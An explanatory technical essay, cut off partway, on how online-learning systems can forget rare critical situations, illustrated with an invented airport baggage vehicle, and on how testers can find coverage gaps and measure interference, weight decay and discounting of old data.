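# Testing whether an online-learning system keeps its competence in rare, critical situations

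## How routine use can weaken a system that keeps learning

Most machine-learning systems stop learning before they enter service. Some keep learning from the data they encounter in use, so that they can adapt to a changing environment or a particular site. But routine use may include almost none of the situations in which a failure would kill someone. Such a system can get better at its daily work while losing an ability it had when it was approved.

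In an invented example, a driverless vehicle tows baggage around an airport. Its obstacle detector has 1,000 encounters a day and learns from all of them. An encounter is any occasion when something appears in or near the vehicle's path and the detector has to judge what it is. Nearly all are with carts, cones, parked equipment and staff on foot. A person lying on the road, such as a collapsed worker, turns up on average once in 100,000 encounters, or once in 100 days. If encounters are independent of one another, a given stretch of 100 days has about a 37% chance of containing no such encounter, and roughly one vehicle in 40 would go a whole year without one.

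### Learning in service, and the alternatives

In online learning, a system changes its own parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) using data it meets while in service. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) calls this continuous learning. A fixed model keeps the parameters it had on release. Periodic retraining falls between the two, as developers collect data from service, train a new version outside service, and test it before release.

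The boundaries between these arrangements are not always sharp in practice. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for people who build and regulate safety-critical systems, also describes nightly updates that go out after a reduced amount of regression testing (repeating tests to check whether a change has damaged something that used to work). For a tester, the question is whether each new version stays unchanged long enough for someone to examine it before it acts. With online learning it normally doesn't. The vehicle's detector changes as the vehicle is driven, so there is no release date that would be a natural time to test it.

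Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, considered this reason enough to advise the US Department of Defense against online learning for now. They consider the usual name a misnomer because such a system continuously changes, and a change can make it better, worse or no different. Somebody then has to keep checking that the new behaviour is an improvement and that the system still meets the old requirements. They would rather record new experiences and use them in periodic retraining, which also lets a whole fleet learn from what one unit has encountered. This would be a substantial benefit at the airport, where a hundred vehicles would together encounter about one person lying down each day, while a vehicle learning alone would encounter one about every 100 days.

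They also argued that machine learning needs far too much experience to learn anything useful in real time. That argument depends on the methods of 2020 and may not hold as methods improve. Faster learning wouldn't remove the worry about old requirements, because a system that learns quickly can also drift quickly from its approved behaviour.

A careless periodic retraining run can do the same damage, because a month's data from those hundred vehicles are just as lopsided, with three million encounters and about 30 people lying down. It does at least give testers a chance to catch the damage before release. However, Haigh, of the firm Haskill Consulting, argues that electronic warfare systems, which jam radio and radar signals or resist jamming, cannot wait until after the mission to learn and must learn from a single observation. She proposes validating the learning process instead of the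 learned model. That is a reasonable aim, though a tester would still need to find out how the process affects performance in cases that the mission never presents.

### How small routine use can be

The employment envelope is the set of conditions in which people use a system day to day. The operating conditions are the full range in which the system has to work, whether or not it has encountered them in use. The two can be very different.

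Suppose the airport's specification covers four kinds of weather, day and night, three areas of the airfield and ten kinds of obstacle. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 240 combinations. A vehicle that spends a dry summer on the day shift in one area, regularly meeting six of the ten kinds of obstacle, works in 6 of the 240, or 2.5%. Even in this normal use, the vehicle gets no regular practice in the other 97.5% of the combinations it must be able to handle.

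Sometimes a system's operating conditions are restricted deliberately. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) propose licensing autonomous systems in stages, much as authorities license drivers for particular vehicles. In their example, a reconnaissance drone meant eventually to fly day and night in all weathers is first licensed only for daytime flights in fair weather and low wind, and its experience in the field provides evidence for a wider licence. This is sensible for a fixed model, but a drone that learns as it flies would spend the restricted period training only in fair weather, without practising whatever it could already do in a gale. Tate and colleagues do call for regression testing before a learning system's licence is renewed. Because of this gap in practice, the tests need to include conditions outside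 the current licence.

Most of the unvisited combinations are probably harmless. The ones that matter most are rare critical situations, which are required operating conditions that seldom or never occur in routine use and in which failure does serious harm. A person lying on the road is one example. An open umbrella blowing across the road is also rare, but misjudging it does little harm. A worker walking across the vehicle's path is as critical as any situation the detector faces, but it happens every day, so the detector keeps getting practice and its mistakes soon show.

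### Forgetting

Forgetting is a fall in performance on something the system could do before, caused by later learning. Psychologists found it in neural networks in the late 1980s. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many shared connections, called weights, and learns by adjusting them. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. At first it even did much worse on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. Their second experiment imitated a study of human memory in which people learned one list of paired items and then a conflicting list. After the same amount of new learning, people still remembered half of the old pairs, while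 the network remembered almost none. The network learned both lists without trouble when it trained on them together. Ratcliff (1990) found similar losses in models of recognition memory, in both small and large networks, sometimes after one exposure to new material.

Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. Interference occurs when an update made for one situation worsens performance in another because both use the same parameters. A lookup table stores every answer separately, so adding an entry never erases an old one, but it has no answer for an input it hasn't stored. A network can handle new inputs because related cases share weights, which is also why a change made for one case can disturb another. This is known as the stability-plasticity dilemma: a system that changes readily enough to learn new things is liable to lose old ones.

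These early experiments show that a trained network can lose an ability simply by learning something else, but we can't use them to predict directly what will happen to the vehicle. The networks were tiny and the tasks changed abruptly, whereas the detector's work hardly changes from day to day and still includes a person lying down every few months. The experiments also don't show how quickly a modern detector would lose an ability.

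### Four failures that look alike

If the vehicle failed to brake for a person on the road after eight months in service, the failure could have at least four causes. Forgetting is the most obvious, and a repair for one cause may not fix another.

The detector may never have learned to recognize people lying down. If the original training data held few of them, its answers for such people were always unreliable, and a pre-service test without them would have missed this. Online learning would then not be the cause, and going back to the approved version would not help. Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that frozen systems, too, can give unpredictable results for kinds of input that are poorly represented in the data.

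Or the case itself may have changed. Perhaps the airport has issued dark rain capes that cover the reflective strips on its workers' clothing, or new floodlights throw shadows across the road. The detector can still be as good as it ever was at detecting people lying down in last year's conditions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues make the more general point that computer vision systems can fail to recognise objects under new lighting, from new viewpoints or against new backgrounds.

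The most awkward possibility is that the system can no longer learn the case, so the obvious remedy of supplying more examples doesn't help much. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how much time, money and data a system needs to learn a new behaviour, and checking that it has kept its original skills. Repeating this measurement over a system's life would also show whether its ability to learn is declining.

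To tell these failures apart, a tester needs old recordings of the situation, some new ones, and a frozen copy of each version of interest. A frozen copy is a copy of the system with learning switched off, so that testing cannot change it. In the simplest cases the results come out like this:

| What went wrong | Earlier version, old recordings | Current version, old recordings | Current version, new recordings | Separate copy, after training on examples |
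|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Improves |
| Learned and forgotten | Passes | Fails | Fails | Improves |
| Case has changed | Passes | Passes | Fails | Improves |
| Can no longer learn | Passes or fails | Fails | Fails | Barely improves |

In practice, these failures can occur together, which makes results harder to interpret. A detector may have forgotten how to detect people lying down and also be facing new capes. The choice of earlier version also affects the result. If the detector was poor at the case on approval, learned it in service by day 120 and had lost it by day 240, a comparison with the approved version alone would suggest that it had never learned the case. Retention compares performance on a situation after further learning with the performance of an earlier, recorded version, so somebody must have kept the earlier versions or their results.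 If an earlier copy detects the person in 98 of 100 staged scenes and the current copy does so in 71 of the same scenes, the loss is 27 percentage points, which the current score alone would not show.

### What the tester has to go on

However thoroughly a tester examines the vehicle before service, the results apply only to the version tested. If the detector updates after every encounter, it will have updated 1,000 times by the end of its first day and 100,000 times by the time it can expect to encounter its first person lying down. In a companion volume on technical methods, Tate and colleagues judge it unlikely that a continuously learning system will keep the performance and limitations it had when first certified, and in their main report they suggest that testing such systems may never end. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) add in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation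 (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that testers, who have traditionally assessed how good a system is today, must now also predict what it might become.

The problem is worse in a fleet. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that two systems of the same type can come to behave differently if they are exposed to different environments. For example, if one baggage vehicle works at a crowded terminal and an identical one works on a quiet cargo apron, their detectors may differ within months, even though the same approval covers both.

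Routine service is a long test of a system in common situations, and a decline there would soon be visible. The Safety Critical Systems Club accepts that loss of competence in rare situations is harder to guard against. Suppose the error rate of the vehicle's detector falls from 1% to 0.5% on routine encounters, while its chance of missing a person lying down rises from 2% to 50%. Over the next 100 days, it makes about 500 fewer routine errors and, on average, about half an extra miss of a person lying down. Accuracy would improve markedly by any overall measure, so the airport would have good reason to be pleased with the detector until an accident happened.

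Even when only the rare cases are counted, the service record is weak evidence of competence, because the system encounters a person lying in the road only three or four times a year. A detector that misses half of these people still has a one-in-eight chance of catching three in a row. Those three encounters, months apart, also test three different versions of the detector. The log may also omit failures, since a detector that misses a person may record a clear road. Unless a human or another sensor saw what happened, a near miss can go unrecorded.

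The tester therefore has to collect the evidence deliberately, first by finding the required situations that routine use leaves out. To judge which cases to watch and how often, the tester then needs to know how updates made for carts and cones can damage the response to a person lying down, and how large and rapid such losses have been in experiments. A rare-case test set is worth building only after these steps. It is a collection of rare critical situations that developers keep for testing and never use for learning, and they run it against frozen copies of the system as it changes. Where competence is slipping, developers can try replay, which mixes stored or generated earlier examples into the data for new updates. Finally, somebody must decide whether the updated system may stay in service and whether it has an adequate fallback. A fallback is a simpler, separately assured behaviour,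 such as stopping the vehicle, that takes over when the learned component cannot be trusted.

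## Finding the situations that routine use leaves out

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also warns that a system can forget rare but important situations when its common uses don't include them. A tester therefore needs a list of those situations for the particular system being tested. The service record contains only what happened, so the tester has to write down the conditions in which the system must work, log the conditions it meets, compare the two, and rank the gaps by both rarity and the harm a failure would do.

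### Writing down the operating conditions

Engineers call a written statement of a system's operating conditions its operational design domain. Aircraft designers have long used a simple one, the flight envelope, which sets out the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft should function. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses a flight envelope to show how a learned component can operate outside its specified domain. In the example, part of the take-off range, at Mach 0.4 to 0.5 and below 15,000 feet, lies outside the specified domain, but the component still operates there. Comparing the specified domain with the conditions of actual use can therefore reveal unapproved use, as well as required conditions that the system never encounters, which are the concern here.

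The tester breaks the domain into factors, such as light, and gives each factor levels, such as day and night. The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone, from temperature to the angle of the sun, and more for terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces. Once numbers, distances and timing vary too, there could easily be billions or trillions of combinations.

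Nobody can check that many combinations, so the list has to be shortened. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) first merge factors that describe nearly the same thing, then work out how the remaining factors depend on one another, remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter, and finally divide continuous quantities into ranges. Their test case is a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If the two aircraft are seconds from their closest approach and far apart in height, they can't collide, so those combinations can be removed. In this test case, the space of combinations shrank by about 60%.

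They keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain, which is the right default, but they would also let developers drop combinations of negligible probability if the certifying authority agrees. A tester looking for rare critical situations should refuse that step, because it would remove cases like a person lying on a wet road at night, which is very improbable on any given day.

### Why routine use leaves gaps

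The simplest reason routine use leaves out a situation is that it is rare, as with the person lying on the road. Routine use can also leave out situations because of the season or place. If the airport puts its vehicles into service in April, they will go months without encountering snow or de-icing fluid. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for fully marked American roads that might later be sent to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, or onto unmarked roads.

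People also keep systems out of difficult situations. If dispatchers sensibly send out a human-driven tractor whenever there is fog, the detector gets no practice in fog, even though its specification includes it. The vehicle's data would look the same if the airport had had no fog that year, so a tester would need the dispatch records to tell the difference.

In military use, peacetime limits the situations a system encounters. Armed forces hold back some radar and radio modes, known as wartime reserve modes, so that an adversary cannot record and study them. An electronic warfare system that learns from the signals it receives could serve for ten years without encountering an enemy mode that it has to recognise on the first day of a war. Low-intensity conflict can also leave out critical conditions. In another of the department's examples, a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS in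 such a conflict later has to work where GPS is unavailable.

Sometimes the system meets the condition but learns nothing from it. Suppose the baggage vehicle has a separate laser scanner that stops it two metres from anything solid. If the scanner stops the vehicle before the detector has produced an output, the detector gets no feedback on whether that output would have been correct. It may even learn the wrong thing, because the journey ended without a collision and a poorly designed training rule could count "clear road" as correct. A human who takes the controls early has the same effect.

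Data filters cause a similar loss. Engineers often discard images that look like sensor faults, and a low dark shape across a wet road can look like a fault. A system that learns only from labelled data also misses any image that nobody labels. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes autonomous vehicles that selectively record moments when the AI and the driver disagree, which reduces the data people must sort through. This captures takeovers well but leaves out cases where the driver and the AI made the same mistake.

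A system can also create gaps in its own experience by successfully avoiding certain situations. The Department of Defense imagines an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. It would then encounter little brown ground and have few chances to learn that most of it is safe. Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, can likewise stop encountering the dangers they have learned to avoid.

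### Logging the conditions of use

These last few causes can make a count of encounters overstate how much practice a system has had. For each encounter, the log should therefore include the level of every factor, the detector's version and judgement, any intervention by a person or a fallback, and whether the data survived filtering and led to an update. Most of the factor levels should come from sources other than the detector, such as a clock, a weather station and the vehicle's position, so that the log doesn't record the detector's mistakes as facts.

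This is much easier to design in than to add later. Porter and colleagues propose building data recording into each system, with a secure pipeline to collect, store and distribute the results, so that testers can use exercises and operational missions previously closed to them. They also suggest fielding a risky system with only its safest capability switched on, while it records what it would have done with the others. The airport could do something similar by letting the detector finish its judgement after the scanner has stopped the vehicle. This would show whether the detector had recognised the person, though it wouldn't recreate the rest of the encounter.

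The National Academies committee is certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data. It wants Air Force platforms to record sensor and actuator data in a form suitable for machine learning and send it back for retraining, but notes that units in the field may lack the bandwidth. A log of conditions needs less bandwidth, since a row of factor levels is much smaller than video.

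The 2025 US guidebooks are relevant to what such a log should contain. The one on autonomous systems defines coverage by the input conditions and their combinations, and it treats test results for a system that learns in service as a snapshot. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the aims of testing include continuously validating fielded learning systems and informing the concept of employment, which is the plan for how people will use the system. In practice, both aims depend on a record of actual use, because without one a tester can't tell whether the system still works in the conditions that the plan assumed.

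### Counting pairs and triples

Checking each factor separately can be badly misleading. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives the example of a small autonomous vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but never snow in sunshine. A check of single factors would find no gap, because snow and sunshine both appear in the data.

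Accidents often involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) cites a crash in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk at night. Investigators had not established the cause when that paper was written, so the case doesn't prove that an unfamiliar combination was to blame. But a test plan that varied light and crossing place separately could have missed the combination.

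Combinatorial coverage measures this kind of gap. It is the number of combinations of factor levels that appear in the data, divided by the number of valid combinations. A tester can calculate it for pairs, triples, or larger groups of factors.

As an example, take four factors in the baggage vehicle's encounters with people, each with two levels. Light is day or night, the surface is dry or wet, the area is the terminal or the cargo apron, and the person is upright or lying down. Suppose that one vehicle works at the terminal by day and on the cargo apron at night, and that in its first 100 days it rains only in the daytime. Its log might look like this:

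| Light | Surface | Area | Person | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Terminal | Upright | 31,480 |
| Day | Wet | Terminal | Upright | 1,219 |
| Night | Dry | Cargo apron | Upright | 7,300 |
| Day | Dry | Terminal | Lying down | 1 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has four combinations of levels, which makes 24 pairs:

| Factors | Pairs in the log | Missing pairs |
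|---|---|---|
| Light and surface | Day–dry, day–wet, night–dry | Night–wet |
| Light and area | Day–terminal, night–cargo | Day–cargo, night–terminal |
| Light and person | Day–upright, day–lying, night–upright | Night–lying |
| Surface and area | Dry–terminal, dry–cargo, wet–terminal | Wet–cargo |
| Surface and person | Dry–upright, dry–lying, wet–upright | Wet–lying |
| Area and person | Terminal–upright, terminal–lying, cargo–upright | Cargo–lying |

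All eight levels occur in the 40,000 encounters, but only 17 of the 24 pairs (71% coverage), 14 of the 32 triples (44%) and 4 of the 16 full combinations do. More driving on the same shifts would add thousands of encounters but might not add any of the missing combinations.

Two staged scenes would supply all seven missing pairs. One would have a person lying on the wet cargo apron by day, and the other a person lying on the wet road at the terminal at night. The detector would still not have faced a person lying on the cargo apron at night, because covering every pair does not cover every combination of three. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which one or two factors caused most software failures and larger groups caused progressively fewer. Those studies give some reason to start with pairs, but a neural network can respond to many features together, so the same pattern may not hold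 for the detector.

Even careful engineers leave such gaps. Kuhn and colleagues report that a set of nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft did not cover every pair. Engineers' handwritten tests for the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered 78.6% of pairs on average, 57% of triples and 13% of combinations of six.

### Comparing two sets of data

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to machine learning in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is the proportion of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that a score of 0 means the second set contains every combination in the first, and 1 means it contains none. If the vehicle's required conditions are the first set and its log is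 the second, the score for pairs is 7/24, or 0.29.

The tester should also compare the required conditions with the original training data. The detector could be forgetting a pair that is in the training data but not in the log, and it may never have learned a pair that is missing from both.

Some evidence suggests that these differences predict performance. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) describe a model that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images showed no drop on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the other region's pairs than the southern images did. *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) gives the size of the southern set as roughly 22,000 images and the northern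 set as 10,000, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result. However, the comparison involves only one pair of regions and one kind of object. It also concerns combinations that a model had not learned, so it can't show how quickly a model forgets combinations it has learned.

Another weakness of the basic measure is that it counts a combination as covered after one appearance. In the vehicle's log, the pair "day–lying" comes from a single person. Lanus and Freeman describe work on frequency as preliminary, although NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* page lists a later method for comparing how often combinations occur. Until such methods mature, a tester can set a minimum, such as 20 usable examples in the past month, and treat any combination below it as a gap.

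A dataset can match the expected frequencies closely overall and still omit a rare critical situation. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completeness, whether data span all the combinations, from representativeness, whether they follow the expected distribution. It measures representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and treats anything below 0.05 as excellent. If one encounter in 100,000 should involve a person lying down and the data contain none, that omission adds only about 0.00002 to the score under the paper's rule for empty categories. The paper also requires a separate completeness check, and detecting missing rare critical situations depends almost entirely on it.

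### Ranking the gaps

A real list of gaps will have far more than seven entries. A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives a rough estimate, from the log, of how often the system will encounter them. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. In the vehicle's log of 40,000 encounters, one combination appears exactly once, so the estimated chance is 1 in 40,000 per encounter, or about one new combination every 100 days.

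That estimate is valid only if encounters are independent draws from a stable distribution. The first wet night would change the distribution and could bring dozens of new encounters in a few hours. The estimate also doesn't cover fog if the vehicle stays in its garage whenever it is foggy.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the method to conditions that a system has met only a few times. In data from wearable motion sensors, they estimated that about 95% of use fell into conditions with fewer than five examples. The figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the conditions. In one of their data sets, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity raised the number of conditions from 14 to 78. Finer divisions reveal gaps that coarse ones hide, but very fine divisions make almost every condition a gap. Testers can therefore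 compare two logs only if they divide both in the same way.

Pal and colleagues also propose scoring each poorly covered condition by multiplying its probability by its harm. This is sensible for estimating total risk, but it doesn't show a tester which harmful conditions an online-learning system rarely gets to practice. Suppose a person lies on the cargo apron at night once in a million encounters, with a harm of 1,000 on some scale, while a new kind of traffic cone appears once in 100 encounters, with a harm of 0.1. Both score 0.001, but only the cones would give the detector regular practice. It is better to sort the conditions by harm first, and then by the time since the system last learned from each one.

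On that basis, the three missing pairs that involve a person lying down go at the top of the vehicle's list. Night–wet and wet–cargo come next, because wet surfaces lengthen stopping distance and reflect lights. Day–cargo and night–terminal can go last, since a vehicle that changes shifts would get practice at both within an hour.

If the ranking uses probabilities, they shouldn't come from the service log alone. An enemy's wartime radar mode has a frequency of zero in peacetime, so multiplying by that frequency would remove it from the list. The tester needs the frequency expected under the condition being tested, in this case war. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anyone will know such distributions for autonomous systems, even without an adversary, so broad probability ranges based on expert judgement are often the best available.

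### Factors that nobody named

These methods find missing combinations of the listed factors, but not factors that nobody thought to list. Suppose the airport stages the two extra scenes and brings its coverage of pairs to 24 out of 24, but the person wears reflective strips in plain view in every encounter and scene. If the tester then adds a fifth factor, whether the strips are visible or covered, the number of pairs rises to 40, of which the data contain 32. Coverage drops from 100% to 80%, although the vehicle and its record haven't changed.

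Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that developers may not know in advance which conditions affect a system, and they describe a way to test which suspected factors matter. Developers train a new model with one combination of conditions left out of the training data, then compare its performance on test cases with and without that combination. For a model detecting aircraft in satellite images, the hour of day affected both the share of aircraft it found and the share of its detections that were correct, while the season affected only the share it found. But developers have to train a new model for each combination, and they can only test conditions they have already thought of.

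Hazard catalogues can suggest factors that a project team would miss. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes one for computer vision, called CV-HAZOP, with 1,469 entries registered by hand. Incident reports from other operators can also suggest such factors, and near misses are more common than accidents. Records of takeovers are especially valuable if the driver gives a reason that identifies a factor, such as "I couldn't see his jacket", rather than just "manual stop". But all these reports depend on somebody noticing a problem.

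Novelty detectors flag inputs unlike the training data, without a person having to notice them. One type records which artificial neurons respond during training and looks for different patterns in service. But as Pal and colleagues point out, such methods score individual inputs and don't measure how much of a system's use has too little data behind it. A novelty detector can also miss the most important cases. For example, the network may respond to a person in a dark cape as it does to a black suitcase, a familiar object at an airport, so the detector would not flag the person. If the network is still learning, its internal patterns change, so the tester should run the detector on a frozen copy or recalibrate it for each version. Testers can also search for failures in a simulator, although it varies only what its designers built into it.

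When one of these methods reveals a new factor, the tester has to add it to the list and count again. The old log has no column for covered strips, so the airport can recount past encounters only if it has kept some of the original images.

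## How learning from routine data damages performance on rare cases

A learning system loses competence on a rare case only if something changes the weights its response depends on, or makes the algorithm give less importance to the data behind them. Routine updates can change those weights directly. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and some algorithms deliberately discount old data. A gap in the system's experience does no damage by itself. If the airport switched off learning and drove the vehicle for ten years without anyone lying in the road, the detector would respond to such a person exactly as it did on the first day.

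### Interference through shared weights

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each example, the algorithm calculates a loss, a number that grows with the error in the output. It also calculates the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, usually written η, sets the size of the step.

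The same slopes give an estimate of what a routine update does to a rare case. When the weights change slightly, the rare-case loss changes by roughly the sum, over all the weights, of its slope times the change in that weight. A routine update changes the weights by −η times the routine gradient, so:

change in rare-case loss ≈ −η × (rare gradient · routine gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If this dot product is negative, the routine update raises the rare-case loss, which is interference. If it is positive, the update improves the rare case too, which *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls transfer. The paper notes that sharing more weights increases the potential for both transfer and interference. The formula is a first approximation. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual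 Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) explains that the omitted part is of order η², which is usually small for a small step.

A model with two weights can show the effect. For an input (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The routine input is (1, 0) and the rare input is (1, 1), so both use w₁, but only the rare input uses w₂. The weights start at (1, −1), which gives the correct outputs of 1 for the routine input and 0 for the rare one. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate η is 0.1.

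While the routine target stays at 1, the routine error and its gradient are zero, so routine examples have no effect on the rare case, however many the model processes. If the routine targets are noisy, w₁ fluctuates around 1 by about 23% of the noise's standard deviation, and the rare output fluctuates with it, but neither drifts.

Suppose the routine target moves from 1 to 2. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n updates w₁ is 2 − 0.9ⁿ. The rare output should still be 0, but it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

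| Routine updates | w₁ | w₂ | Routine loss | Rare output (should be 0) | Rare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −1 | 0.405 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.19 | −1 | 0.328 | 0.19 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1.65 | −1 | 0.061 | 0.65 | 0.212 |
| 50 | 1.99 | −1 | 0.000 | 0.99 | 0.495 |

The weight w₂, which only the rare case uses, never changed. To keep the rare output at 0, w₂ would have had to fall to −2 as w₁ rose to 2, and only rare examples could have lowered it.

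The formula fails on the first step. The rare output is still correct then, so the rare gradient is (0, 0), the dot product is zero, and the formula predicts no harm. But the rare loss rises by 0.005, all of it from the part of order η². On the second step, the routine gradient is (−0.9, 0) and the rare gradient is (0.1, 0.1). Their dot product is −0.09, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.009, but the true rise is 0.013.

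Checking for conflicting gradients can miss this damage, because the check finds no conflict on a case that the system has learned perfectly. Comparing the weight change with the rare input is safer. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses the fact that a layer's linear output for an old input stays the same if the weight change and that input have a dot product of zero. Here the first weight change is (0.1, 0) and the rare input is (1, 1), so their dot product is 0.1, which is how far the rare output moved.

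At the airport, the routine target might move when contractors lay flat, dark rubber covers over some cables that cross the road. The detector reports an obstacle at each cover, the feedback marks every report as wrong, and within a few days the detector responds less to low, dark shapes. This is an improvement, since the vehicle no longer stops for the covers. But the detector could now also miss a person lying down in dark clothing, because that person is a low, dark shape too.

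One rare example undoes little of the damage. In the two-weight model, a single correct rare example after the 50 routine updates lowers both weights by about 0.1 and brings the rare output from roughly 1 down to 0.8. The next few dozen routine examples push w₁ back up to 2, which raises the rare output to 0.9. Each rare example therefore permanently removes only a tenth of the remaining error. At one rare example every 100 days, the error would take 22 examples, or about six years, to fall below 0.1. Replay addresses this by presenting rare examples more often.

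A real network has millions of weights, and the model above can't predict how much of the overlap between two cases is harmful. Researchers can at least measure whether two gradients conflict, often with cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). *Affect and Effect* (2026) measured it in networks that learned to classify emotions from the brain-wave recordings of one person after another. Gradients for successive people still interfered when the training method restrained changes to the weights that mattered for earlier people. This is evidence that interference is hard to suppress, but brain recordings probably differ more from person to person than an airport's obstacles do from month to month, so a tester can't use the result to estimate how much interference to expect in the detector.

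### Decay of unused weights

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update. Developers use it because networks with smaller weights tend to generalise better. Training on routine data restores the weights that routine cases use, but a weight that only a rare case uses keeps shrinking.

Suppose decay shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per encounter. The usual rule multiplies the learning rate by the decay coefficient, so values of 0.001 and 0.01 would produce this decay. At 1,000 encounters a day, an unused weight would lose half its value in about 69 days. After 100 days, it would be at about 37% of its original value (0.99999^100,000).

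In the two-weight model, w₁ stays very close to 1 because every routine example corrects it, while w₂ shrinks from −1 to −0.37. The output on the rare case therefore rises from 0 to 0.63, even though this time the routine target never moved and routine performance hardly changed. A tester who checked only for changes in the airport's routine would have no reason to suspect a loss.

Occasional rare examples don't keep the weight at its original value either. If one arrives every 100 days and the learning rate is 0.1, each example restores a tenth of the gap between the weight and its original value, and the weight then decays by 63% before the next one. It eventually settles at about 5.5% of its original value just before each example.

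The loss can compound in a network with several layers. The response to a person lying down might depend on a chain of two weights that routine cases don't use. The chain's strength is the product of the two weights, so in the same 100 days it falls to 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, of its original value. But if the rare case relies mostly on weights that routine cases also use, decay alone does little damage. A tester should ask the developers for the decay per update and the number of updates per day, and can then calculate in a minute whether decay is worth investigating.

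### Discounting old evidence

Recursive least squares is an older method of online learning that fits a linear model to a stream of readings and updates the fit after each one. It is common in adaptive control, where a controller estimates how a machine behaves and adjusts itself to match. A detector could use the method to train its final layer, which is often linear. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) gives a full account of how the method behaves when the data stop covering some of the possibilities.

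At each step, the method chooses the parameters that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all past readings. Each reading's weight is λ raised to the power of its age, where λ, the forgetting factor, is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 weights all readings equally, while a lower value favours recent ones so that the estimate can follow a changing machine. Goel and colleagues report that engineers usually find a suitable value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error, and that performance is extremely sensitive to the choice.

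At λ = 0.999 per encounter, the vehicle's effective memory is about 1,000 encounters, or one day. An event from 100 days ago has a weight of 0.999^100,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even at λ = 0.9999, its weight is only 0.00005. To keep half the weight on a 100-day-old event, λ would have to be about 0.999993, which is far outside the usual range. The system would then probably adapt too slowly to the changes that led the engineers to use a forgetting factor.

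Developers who retrain from scratch on a rolling store of the last 30 days of data discount old data more abruptly, giving each example full weight for 30 days and none afterwards. About three-quarters of such stores from a single vehicle would contain no example of a person lying down.

During routine operation, recursive least squares often leaves its estimate for the rare case unchanged while its record of the information behind that estimate shrinks. The method keeps this record for each direction, meaning each combination of parameters. At every new reading, it multiplies the whole record by λ and adds information only in the directions that the reading's input involves. Goel and colleagues work through a case with one parameter whose input falls to zero and stays there. The estimate stops changing because new readings contain no information about the parameter, while the computed uncertainty,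 the inverse of the information, grows by a factor of 1/λ at each step. At λ = 0.999, it grows about 22,000-fold in ten days. Control engineers call this estimator windup or covariance windup.

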